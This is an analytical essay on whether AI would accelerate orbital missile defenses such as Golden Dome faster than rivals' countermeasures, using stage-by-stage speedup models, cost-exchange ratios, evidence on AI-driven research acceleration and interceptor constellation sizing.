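# Whether AI speeds up countermeasures as much as orbital missile defenses

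## The shield, the answers to it and why their relative speed matters

An orbital missile defense is a fleet of armed satellites that destroys nuclear missiles in flight. A state with advanced AI might design and build one much faster than any state could before, but a rival could also use AI to speed up work on the weapons and tricks that defeat it. The question is whether AI speeds up the defense more, the countermeasures more, or both equally.

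Here, the builder is the state that builds the shield, and the rival is the nuclear-armed state whose missiles the shield has to stop. The builder's main weapon is the space-based interceptor, a satellite carrying a small rocket that destroys a missile or warhead by colliding with it. According to FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), the US Air Force set up a program for such interceptors in 1961. The idea drew the most attention under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. SDI produced a design named Brilliant Pebbles, which the United States never deployed. Each interceptor would have ridden inside a satellite with its own sensor, so the system would not have needed separate satellites to spot launches and pass on the target.

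### A missile's flight and what a defense can do about it

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to reach another continent. Its engines burn for the first few minutes, called the boost phase. Satellites can detect the bright exhaust from far away, and the missile is still carrying all its warheads and decoys. A hit during this phase destroys all the warheads at once, "before it can send out decoys", as Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute says in Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which does nonpartisan cost analysis for the US Congress, puts the boost phase at three to five minutes in a report quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. In that time the defender has to notice the launch, recognize it as a threat,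 decide to fire and get an interceptor to the missile. Ground-based interceptors outside a large country are unlikely to reach a missile launched from deep inside it in time, which is the main reason for putting interceptors in orbit.

Once the engines stop, the missile releases its warheads and any decoys, which coast through space for about twenty minutes during the midcourse phase. The defense has more time here, and interceptors launched from the ground can reach the targets. But space has no air to slow anything down, so a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. The defense has to tell real warheads from decoys and debris, a task engineers call discrimination.

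Re-entry solves that problem because air resistance slows the light objects more than the warheads. But by then perhaps a minute remains before impact, and each interceptor battery can protect only the area around it, so covering a whole country this way takes a great many batteries.

The constellation must be large because its satellites have to orbit low. To reach a missile during boost, an interceptor must orbit at roughly 300 to 500 kilometers, where a satellite circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and cannot stay over one place. Its reach is roughly its interceptor's speed multiplied by the time available, which is the missile's burn time minus the release time (the delay between the missile's launch and the moment the interceptor fires). If the missile burns for four minutes, the release time is one minute and the interceptor averages 4 kilometers per second, the reach is about 720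 kilometers. A circle of that radius covers 0.3 percent of the Earth's surface, so with satellites spread evenly around the globe, about one in 300 is in range of a given launch site at a given moment. The builder can raise that share by choosing orbits that concentrate satellites over the rival's latitudes, but most of the fleet will always be out of range.

The rival has four kinds of countermeasure. It can release decoys, so that the defense wastes interceptors on objects that carry no bomb. It can build warheads that maneuver off the path the defense predicted. It can build more missiles and launch enough of them at once to outnumber the interceptors within reach. Or it can use anti-satellite weapons to destroy, blind, jam or disable the satellites, and send its missiles through the gap. A change to the shield that restores its effect is called a counter-countermeasure, and the contest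 can go on for many rounds.

### What a shield would have to cancel

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to launch a second strike, which is retaliation with the weapons that survive an enemy's first attack. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written in the late 1950s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that this deterrence "is not automatic". He thought people underestimated the difficulty partly because they saw the arms race as matching the other side's striking forces. A large arsenal deters very little if an enemy could destroy it on the ground.

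A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Even a state far behind in wealth, science and conventional arms can resist by threatening to destroy its opponent's cities in a second strike, and few aims would be worth that loss. A state seeking a decisive advantage would therefore have to neutralize its rivals' second strikes, and analysts dispute whether AI could make that possible.

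The shield would not have to do all of this alone. Suppose the rival has 300 missiles and the builder's first strike destroys nine in ten of them. If the shield then stops nine in ten of the remaining thirty, three get through. The number that get through is called the leakage, and it would be thirty if the shield faced all 300 missiles with the same success rate. So a shield too thin to stop a full attack can still alarm a rival, because the rival has to consider that the builder might strike first and use the shield against the missiles that survive.

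But this arithmetic is optimistic for the side building the shield. A rival that trusts its warning sensors can launch before the first strike lands, and the shield would then face nearly the whole force. Missiles on submarines at sea are hard to find, so a first strike would struggle to destroy nine in ten. A shield that stops nine missiles out of ten may also stop far fewer than 27 out of 30 if all 30 are launched together. Even if only three got through, three missiles with several warheads each could destroy several cities.

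### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, set the standard that analysts still apply to missile defenses. In a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, recorded in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he described a long transition in which the superpowers would cut their nuclear arms and rely increasingly on non-nuclear defenses. The defenses had to meet conditions that became known as the Nitze criteria, which the biography *America's Cold Warrior* gives as "survivability and cost-effectiveness at the margin".

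Survivability means that the rival cannot simply destroy the defense before using its missiles. Cost-effectiveness at the margin means that the builder can add to the defense more cheaply than the rival can add whatever is needed to beat it. If the second condition fails, the shield gives the rival a reason to build more weapons. A week after Nitze's speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam noted that the Soviets were already arguing that SDI would force them to enlarge their missile force. SDI was still only research. Reagan's May 1985 directive, the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative*, gave its purpose as finding out whether and how advanced defensive technologies could help.

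The cost-exchange ratio puts a number on the second condition. It is what the builder must spend to offset each dollar that the rival spends on countermeasures:

cost-exchange ratio = builder's added spending ÷ rival's added spending

If the rival buys $1 million of decoys and the builder needs $5 million of interceptors to restore the shield, the ratio is 5. Nitze's test requires a ratio below 1. A builder that fails the test can still win if it is rich enough. At a ratio of 5, a state that can spend ten times as much as its rival stays ahead. The test shows whether the rival has a reason to keep trying to defeat the shield.

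Supporters of SDI thought the cost-exchange ratio was moving in their favor. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* disputed the claim that countering the American system would cost only 1 or 2 percent as much as the system itself. It argued that such figures rested on old technologies and doctrines, and that costs change when technology does. This was a poor forecast about the 1980s, since no orbital shield followed, but the logic is sound. A cost-exchange ratio depends on the technology of its day, and AI could push it in either direction, which is the reason to consider AI here.

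### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

The current American attempt is Golden Dome, a layered missile defense that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. The order called for protection against attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which include Russia and China. The program's director, General Michael Guetlein, has since described a narrower goal. He said on September 17 that the priority is defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, connects mostly existing systems. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as lasers and other directed-energy weapons. Trump at first expected the whole system to be "fully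 operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

In May 2026 CBO estimated that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion to develop, deploy and run for 20 years. About 60 percent of that would pay for 7,800 space-based interceptors, which could engage 10 ICBMs launched at nearly the same time. CBO assumes two shots at each missile, or 20 interceptors. Because of the geometry described above, keeping 20 within reach of the launch area takes 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for each one in position. Thin air at that height drags the satellites down, so each would need replacing about every five years, for a total of about 30,000 launched over two decades. The estimate leaves out the orbital midcourse interceptors that the Pentagon is also exploring.

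Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over 10 years and says outside analysts do not understand the design. He may be right, but the Pentagon has refused CBO's requests for briefings, so outsiders have had no way to correct themselves. The two figures cover different periods, and CBO suspects they also cover different systems, because the Pentagon either plans something more limited than the order describes or expects other budgets to pay for part of it. Guetlein's September speech points to the first explanation.

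Testing has not gone far. The first large-scale trials checked command-and-control software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In August Guetlein announced that 12 companies competing to build the interceptors had passed ground tests, which included passing data from sensor to interceptor and running propulsion systems. Flight tests begin in 2027, when each team must send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, a much easier task than hitting a missile. The Pentagon still wants an initial capability by the summer of 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

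A dispute over funding may delay the shield further. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a special one-time bill and only $398 million through the ordinary budget. Senate appropriators objected to that method and offered $9.4 billion in ordinary funds instead. In August Guetlein warned that the program was at risk if Congress could not agree on how to pay for it.

China may have got further in one respect. In October it fired a projectile from a satellite, Shiyan-33, at a missile launched from Earth, according to three people cited in The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report of December 4. This is the first publicly known attempt of its kind, and nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit. Outside evidence is thin. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden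 Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the tracking company LeoLabs told Axios it saw minor signs of possibly unusual behavior on two dates, one of them October 27, but not enough to link the satellite to a weapons test. US officials see the weapon as a threat to American satellites as well as to missiles. If they are right, the same hardware could be used as part of a missile shield or to attack one.

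### Supporters, critics and the pace of the race

The case for orbital defense is stronger than it looks from the cost figures alone. Boost-phase interception avoids the decoy problem, which has troubled ground-based defenses for decades, and only weapons in orbit can attempt it over the interior of a large country. General Chance Saltzman, as head of the US Space Force, argued that the government has a duty to protect its citizens from growing missile threats and that American industry can solve the technical problems. He also said that rivals had already put interceptors in space. That claim was exaggerated in February 2026, when a spokesperson explained that it referred to things like ground-launched anti-satellite missiles and a satellite with a grappling arm, but it looks less exaggerated after the Shiyan-33 reports.

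CBO judged that Russia or China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with the forces they already have, and that smaller adversaries might respond with more missiles or better countermeasures. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense told Responsible Statecraft that the cost estimate might be low, since the system could need as many as 1,000 interceptors for every missile fired. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, thinks that putting American interceptors in orbit would cross a red line and that other states would then cross it too, creating more debris and more danger to the satellites on which the United States depends.

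To some extent the two camps are arguing about different shields. A defense against a handful of North Korean missiles could be worth having and still leave Russia's deterrent untouched. A decisive strategic advantage would require a shield large enough to undermine a deterrent like Russia's, and the critics have a strong case against that shield at today's costs. CBO's system needs 780 satellites for each missile it can engage at once. AI would have to lower that number, or make the satellites much cheaper, before the rival had a countermeasure ready.

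Trump ordered Golden Dome in January 2025 and the Pentagon plans to finish it in 2035, so a rival has about ten years to notice the shield, decide on an answer and field it. That currently looks like plenty of time. Suppose AI cut the time needed to build the shield from ten years to one. A rival that still needed five years to respond would have no answer for four years after the shield was finished. If AI also cut the rival's response time to six months, the rival would be ready before the shield was, as it is now.

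Whether AI would speed up the shield and its countermeasures by the same factor involves two questions. The first is whether, if both states have the same AI, it cuts the time and cost of building interceptors more than those of building decoys, missiles and anti-satellite weapons. The second is what happens if the state building the shield has better AI than its rival, or gets it a year earlier. Even if AI did more for decoys than for interceptors, a builder far enough ahead in AI might still finish its shield before the rival had working decoys.

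## How faster design, testing and production change the race

A weapons program has to design, test, produce and deploy a weapon, and AI may shorten some of these stages much more than others. It can draft many versions of a guidance program overnight, but a factory still has to build every satellite and a rocket still has to carry it into orbit. The two sides also divide their time differently among the stages, because the side building the defense needs thousands of satellites, while a rival that adds decoys to missiles it already owns may need only a few hundred sets. The same AI can therefore help one side more than the other.

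If each stage begins when the previous one ends, the length of a program is

total time = design time ÷ design speedup + testing time ÷ testing speedup + production time ÷ production speedup

Each time on the right is how long the stage would take without AI, and production includes deployment. A speedup of 1 means AI does not help, and a speedup of 10 turns a year into about five weeks. Real programs overlap their stages, for example by ordering parts before the tests are over. That saves time if the tests go well but wastes it if a failure forces engineers to change parts they have already made. The sum ignores this overlap but is close enough to show how the race works.

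The stages that AI shortens least soon take up most of the time that remains. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI speeds up only the work that takes a fraction p of a program's original time, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), no matter how fast that work becomes. Suppose design takes three years of a ten-year program. An AI that did all the design work instantly would still leave seven years of testing and production, so the whole program would be about 1.4 times as fast.

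The essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI could make a disarming first strike practical, partly by making a shield of about 100,000 space-based interceptors affordable. Yet it also says that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up research, because people could not run experiments and report the results fast enough.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The shield takes 3 years to design, 2 to test and 5 to produce and deploy. The countermeasure takes 1.5 years to design, 1 to test and 1 to produce. The rival also needs 1.5 years to notice the shield and decide on an answer, and AI does not shorten that delay. The shield's builder has no such delay because the example starts after it has decided to build.

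Without AI, the shield takes 10 years and the rival answers in 5. Now give both sides an AI that speeds up design by 10, testing by 1.5 and production by 2:

shield: 3 ÷ 10 + 2 ÷ 1.5 + 5 ÷ 2 = 0.3 + 1.3 + 2.5 = 4.1 years

rival: 1.5 + 1.5 ÷ 10 + 1 ÷ 1.5 + 1 ÷ 2 = 1.5 + 0.15 + 0.67 + 0.5 = 2.8 years

The rival still finishes its countermeasure first, but its lead has shrunk from five years to a little over one. If production also speeds up tenfold, the shield takes 2.1 years and the countermeasure 2.4, so the shield is ready about three months earlier. The shield finishes first if production speeds up by more than a factor of about 5.9.

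| Speedup for both sides | Shield ready (years) | Countermeasure ready (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 5 |
| Instant design, nothing else faster | 7 | 3.5 |
| Design 10, testing 1.5, production 2 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Design 10, testing 1.5, production 10 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Everything 10 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Both sides get the same speedups in every row, but the builder gains more. Production is half of the builder's program and only a fifth of the rival's, so faster factories save the builder much more time. The rival's 1.5 years of noticing and deciding do not shrink, and in the fourth row they make up more than 60 percent of its response time.

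Faster design alone helps the builder much less. In the second row, AI makes design instant but does not speed up factories, launches or tests, and the rival still finishes in half the builder's time.

If AI speeds up every stage by the same factor s, the shield takes 10 ÷ s years and the rival takes 1.5 + 3.5 ÷ s. The shield comes first once s passes about 4.3. As s grows further, the builder's lead approaches 1.5 years but can't exceed it, because even an instant shield would be ahead only by the time the rival takes to notice and decide. If the rival could do that in six months, the shield would come first only above a speedup of 13, and its lead would stay below six months.

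### When the rival's clock starts

The rival's delay therefore matters as much as any speedup, and 1.5 years could be wrong in either direction.

It would be too short if the builder could hide the early work. Suppose the rival learned nothing until the builder started production, and only then began its 1.5 years. Without AI, it would finish in year 10, at the same time as the shield. With speedups of 10, 1.5 and 2, production would start after 1.6 years and the rival would be ready after 4.5 years, about four months after the shield. So secrecy could open a gap even if factories sped up only twofold. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that a state might disguise orbital weapons as an unrelated constellation, such as a data center in space, but adds that espionage could expose the plan. Hiding thousands of armed satellites would be difficult, and the builder would have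 to test some of them in orbit first.

For a shield like Golden Dome, a 1.5-year delay before the rival starts looks too long. The plan has been public since January 2025, and a rival could have begun work on its answer that week. If every stage speeds up by the same factor s, a rival that starts on the same day as the builder always finishes first in this example, because 3.5 ÷ s is less than 10 ÷ s. The rival may also have prepared countermeasures years before the shield existed. States with nuclear missiles have thought about decoys since the 1960s.

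But a state can notice a threat long before it acts on it. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior American national security officials on OpenAI's behalf for *AI and International Security*, and many of the officials thought that adoption would decide how much AI changed the military. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that the effect depended mainly on "the assimilation process" and less on the technology. The paper describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, so that a century of military science happens every decade, and says that no existing institution is ready for that. Faster research does not by itself speed up budgeting, committee decisions or disputes between services to match.

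Pruet and colleagues also say AI may sharpen awareness of a rival's activities, which would shorten the part of the delay spent noticing them. The time spent deciding how to respond seems harder to shorten, although a government could do much of the deciding in advance by agreeing on what would trigger a response and paying for the design work early. If a rival does that, the builder loses most of its advantage in the example.

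Even when the shield comes first, the lead may give the builder little advantage. In the fourth row of the table, the builder has about three months with a working shield and no countermeasure against it. The builder would have to strike or make demands in those months, relying on a system that had never faced a real attack. The example also assumes that the rival's existing missiles cannot overwhelm the finished shield, but CBO judged that Russia or China could already overwhelm the system it studied.

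### Equal cuts in cost

AI could also make weapons cheaper, and here equal effects cancel exactly. Cutting both sides' costs by the same percentage leaves the cost-exchange ratio unchanged. If the ratio is 5 and AI cuts both costs by 90 percent, the builder needs $500,000 of interceptors instead of $5 million, but the decoys they offset now cost $100,000 instead of $1 million, so the ratio is still 5. In general,

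new ratio = old ratio × (share of the builder's cost that remains ÷ share of the rival's cost that remains)

If interceptors became 90 percent cheaper and decoys only 50 percent cheaper, the ratio would fall from 5 to 1 (5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5). The builder would need a larger difference to get below 1 and pass Nitze's test.

Amdahl's law applies to costs as well. If design is a tenth of a satellite's cost, making design free lowers the total by only 10 percent. The rest goes to materials, factory work and launch, and AI has to reduce those costs too for the price to fall much.

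Equal cost cuts still help the builder in one way, because the ratio counts only new spending and a rival like Russia has already paid for hundreds of missiles. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first working shield would cost $1 trillion and AI makes everything 90 percent cheaper. The builder saves $900 billion, while the rival saves nothing on the missiles it already has. A shield that no government would have paid for might now fit into a defense budget. But the builder would still have to spend five dollars to counter each dollar the rival then spends on decoys, so a cheaper shield may start a race that the builder loses.

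### What AI has sped up so far

In the worked example, the shield comes first only if production speeds up a lot. The best evidence on speedups covers AI research and ordinary software, not production.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. It reviewed internal test results, computing use, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration.

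Lorica reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

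To double the overall pace of AI progress, AI must speed up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the methods come faster, they have to come perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the output with the same computers takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner. Cotra estimates a labor speedup of around 10 but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally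 estimated about 12.

A tenfold speedup in thinking, coding and writing may therefore have produced a twofold speedup in results. This fits the worked example well, where a tenfold design speedup is only one part of the program. Weapons programs could easily speed up less than AI research, because testing a rocket motor requires a motor, a test stand and a crew, while an AI experiment runs in a data center and can start as soon as the code is ready.

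How much the bottleneck slows progress depends on whether more of one input can make up for less of another. In Cotra's model it partly can, so extra labor always helps a little. A stricter assumption is that every unit of output needs a fixed amount of each input. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, has discussed that case for coding. If work other than coding takes half the time and nothing can replace it, faster coding can at most double the amount of code produced. Weapons testing looks closer to the strict case, because analysis can't replace the first firing of a new motor.

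METR has also recently measured AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the original measurements, the horizon doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, design work that is out of reach today could be routine within a year or two, long before anyone finishes an orbital shield.

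The tasks behind that trend mostly have answers that a computer can check. In the same study, METR also gave models tasks that require judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train AI by letting it try a task many times and rewarding success, which is difficult when success is slow to confirm.

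Data from inside the companies also show shorter task horizons than benchmarks do. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in the software that runs its models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal figures with extrapolations from benchmarks and finds that the length of task AI completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google than the extrapolations predict. Both sets of numbers can be right, because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a clear test of success, which work inside a company often lacks.

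Some weapons work resembles the benchmarks. A guidance program that steers a simulated interceptor into a simulated missile either hits or misses, so an AI can try millions of versions and keep the best. It can do the same with a program that steers a simulated warhead away from an interceptor, so the benchmark findings probably apply to both sides. They apply much less well to deciding what the shield must be able to do, or to finding out why two subsystems from different companies do not work together, which takes a lot of time in large military programs.

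### From written code to finished products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closest to measuring how a speedup changes as work moves through several stages. They followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with developers from a year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks.

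Developers who used every generation of tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 percent more commits, which are sets of related changes saved together, and worked on 50 percent more projects, but they put out only 30 percent more releases, which are finished versions for people to use. Across four major app stores, new apps became somewhat more common, but their total use did not increase.

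Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still have to do after AI has quickly written the code, such as reviewing it, combining it with other code and deciding whether to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, on a scale where zero means that neither can replace the other and higher values mean that replacement is easier. At 0.25, even unlimited automatic coding would raise output by only a limited amount.

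Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of that limit. Commits rose to 2.8 times their old level and releases to 1.3 times. Those two numbers fit a process in which AI makes about 36 percent of the work 2.8 times as fast and doesn't change the rest. Even if AI did that 36 percent instantly, the whole process would be only about 1.6 times as fast as it was without AI, up from 1.3. This is a simplification, since the newest tools also help with some of the later steps, and better tools may take over more of them.

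The exact figures should not be applied to missiles, because Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their estimates may not hold elsewhere. The pattern of shrinking gains is more likely to carry over. It may be stronger in weapons, because a working program can be copied at almost no cost, while a working interceptor design still has to be built several thousand times.

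OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, but that overall progress probably will not increase as quickly as those measures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

### Engines, satellites and factories

None of these studies gives a speedup for designing rocket engines, manufacturing satellites or running factories with robots. Those numbers matter most in the worked example, because the shield comes first only if production becomes much faster.

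AI may bring smaller gains in hardware than in software, at least at first. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says that AI companies are already working on automated electrical design, but that automated hardware design is more speculative because current models reason poorly about physical objects. It attributes this weakness to a shortage of training data, which it expects companies to fix once doing so is profitable. AI could then speed up design by turning a set of requirements into drawings ready for a machine shop. To speed up production, AI would have to make factories run faster or help build new ones, which need buildings, machine tools and supplies of special materials.

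Better design could also shorten the later stages. An AI might design an interceptor with half as many parts, or one that existing car factories could assemble, which would save years of production. The stage model leaves out this effect because it uses a separate number for each speedup. The effect probably helps the builder more, since the builder has far more to produce. Making a countermeasure easier to mass-produce helps little if only a few hundred copies are needed.

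If AI doubled the pace of weapons design, as it seems to have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and changed nothing else, the shield in the example would take 8.5 years and the countermeasure 4.25. The rival would still lead by more than four years. AI would change the race decisively only if it sped up manufacturing and launches, much as it has begun to speed up coding.

AI would have to overcome delays like the recent one to the Next Generation Interceptor, a ground-based missile that will replace the current interceptors defending the United States against ICBMs. In April 2024, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency chose Lockheed Martin to build it (Judson, 2024, *Lockheed chosen to build new homeland missile defense interceptor*). Problems with a rocket motor then delayed the program by 18 months (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed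 says*).

Lockheed Martin was still testing the motors in August 2026. *Lockheed Martin completes burst test of NGI’s second-stage motor case* (Singsit, 2026) describes a burst test, in which engineers raise the pressure inside a motor's casing until it breaks, to learn how much it can take. A few days later Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had successfully fired the second-stage motor in a static test, with the motor fixed to the ground. The company still had a design review ahead of it, more than two years after winning the contract.

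AI might have caught the motor problem in a simulation or found the cause sooner, but engineers would still have had to make new hardware and fire it. A delay in one part can decide which side finishes first, even when AI speeds up everything else. In the worked example, with tenfold faster production, the shield is ready after 2.1 years and the countermeasure after 2.4. An 18-month delay would push the shield to 3.6 years, more than a year after the countermeasure.

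An orbital missile defense has more parts that can delay it than a countermeasure does, because it also needs sensors, communications and launches. The US Space Force postponed the first launch of its next generation of missile-warning satellites to 2026 (Albon, *Space Force’s first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*, 2025). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had long warned that the launch would slip by at least a year. If an interceptor fleet depends on such satellites, a delay to either the interceptors or the satellites delays the whole defense.

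Offensive missile programs also face delays. The United States is replacing its Minuteman III ICBMs with a new missile called Sentinel, a project that also replaces more than 600 facilities across five states. *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that GAO found software delays in the program. A rival that answered a shield with an entirely new missile force could face similar delays and might also need ten years, so it would do much better to put new decoys on its old missiles.

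How much AI could shorten these delays depends on what caused them. AI is already good at reducing software problems like Sentinel's, but the interceptor's motor problem involved physical hardware. If AI mostly removes software delays, it will help whichever side was waiting for software. An orbital shield needs a great deal of software to connect its sensors to its interceptors, so its builder could gain more than its rival. Golden Dome's first large tests concerned this kind of software.

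### Who has to test against whom

The example gives both sides the same testing speedup, but they need different kinds of tests. A rival can launch a missile along its own test range, release decoys and watch them with its own radars and telescopes. If a decoy tumbles in a way that a real warhead would not, engineers can change the design and fly another. The builder has to make a defense that works against decoys the rival has kept secret or has not invented yet.

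The political scientist James Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) supports the case that AI will not end nuclear deterrence. As the volume's editors summarize it, Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, would not create a perfect defense against nuclear attack, because the task is too complex, real-world testing is impossible, and the other side has many options, including decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons.

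The builder of a shield can test parts of it, such as whether one interceptor hits one missile. But it cannot test the whole fleet of interceptors against a full attack by a rival's real missiles and countermeasures, which is what the shield exists to stop.

Proving that a missile shield works can take many more tests than proving that a decoy does. A weapon that succeeds with probability r on each try passes n tests in a row with probability r to the power n. A weapon that worked half the time would pass five straight tests only 3 percent of the time, so five straight successes are enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that a weapon works more than half the time. Showing a success rate above 90 percent takes 29 straight successes, and above 99 percent takes 299. A shield meant to cancel a nuclear deterrent needs the higher rates. A rival needs only a few warheads to get through,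 so it may be content with decoys that work half the time.

The calculation overstates the shield's reliability in two ways. It assumes that the tests are independent, but one hidden software mistake could make every interceptor miss. The tests also measure performance only against the targets used, so when the rival changes its decoys, the builder has to start counting tests again.

The rival also has trouble testing its decoys, because it does not know exactly how the builder's sensors detect an object or how the software sorts warheads from debris. A decoy that fools the rival's radar might not fool the builder's infrared cameras. The builder's satellites and ships can also record how new decoys behave in test flights, and AI could learn from those recordings. The rival can avoid this by testing rarely, but then it will be less sure that its decoys work.

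A defense that intercepts missiles only during the boost phase, before they release their decoys, avoids much of this problem. It is still vulnerable to other surprises, such as a missile that burns for a shorter time than its builder expected or an attack on the defense's satellites.

AI could reduce the builder's burden by inventing countermeasures to test the shield against. In simulation, one system could design thousands of decoys and evasive maneuvers while another learned to beat them. This is probably the best argument that AI will speed up testing for the shield by much more than a factor of 1.5, and the builder might think of tricks before the rival does. But the results are reliable only if the simulation's assumptions about how real objects look and move in space are accurate. The builder can check those assumptions by flying its own copies of the decoys, but building and launching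 them is slow. The rival can run the same kind of search for whatever the simulated shield handles worst, and it needs to find only one weakness.

The order of events also favors the rival. The builder has to settle on an interceptor's motor and sensors before producing thousands of copies, while the rival can wait to see what goes into orbit before finishing its decoys. The builder can still update the software on satellites already in orbit, and AI should make those updates fast. But if beating a new decoy requires a different sensor, the builder has to make and launch replacement satellites.

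## Building and running the interceptor constellation

The cost of an orbital missile defense depends on how many satellites it needs, what each one costs to build and launch, and how long they last. AI could improve most of these factors, some much more than others, but cheaper rockets might save more money than AI does.

### How many interceptors the shield needs

Sam Lair, Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein published a model of the fleet's size in September 2026 for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank. They took the model from a 1990 article by Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, two physicists who supported Brilliant Pebbles. Its main quantity is the absentee ratio, the number of satellites the builder needs in orbit for each one within reach of a missile launch.

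The model uses the interceptor's speed and release time, the missile's burn time, the number of missiles launched together, the radius of the area they come from, and the highest latitude the shield has to cover:

reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time) + radius of the launch area

absentee ratio = area of the defended band of latitudes ÷ (π × reach²)

interceptors needed = absentee ratio × number of missiles

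The band extends equally far north and south of the equator because a satellite's orbit does. A larger launch area helps the builder because more satellites can reach some part of it.

The most demanding case in the report is the Hami field in western China, which has 110 missile silos. The US Defense Department expects China's northern silos to hold solid-fuel missiles of the DF-31 family, and Lair, Lewis and Stein estimate that these burn for about 190 seconds. An interceptor released 30 seconds into the burn has 160 seconds left, enough to travel 640 kilometers at 4 kilometers per second. Adding the field's 25-kilometer radius gives a circle with a radius of 665 kilometers. This circle covers about 1.4 million of the roughly 345 million square kilometers between 42.45 degrees north and south, so one satellite in 248 is within reach. Stopping 110 missiles therefore takes 27,319 satellites.

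The table gives the number of satellites for this and two other cases, all with interceptors that fly at 4 kilometers per second.

| Missiles launched together | Release time 45 s | Release time 30 s | Release time 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 from Chinese silos | 33,007 | 27,319 | 22,985 |
| 4 fast-burning North Korean missiles | 9,141 | 5,646 | 3,830 |
| 34 Russian Sarmats | 2,906 | 2,646 | 2,420 |

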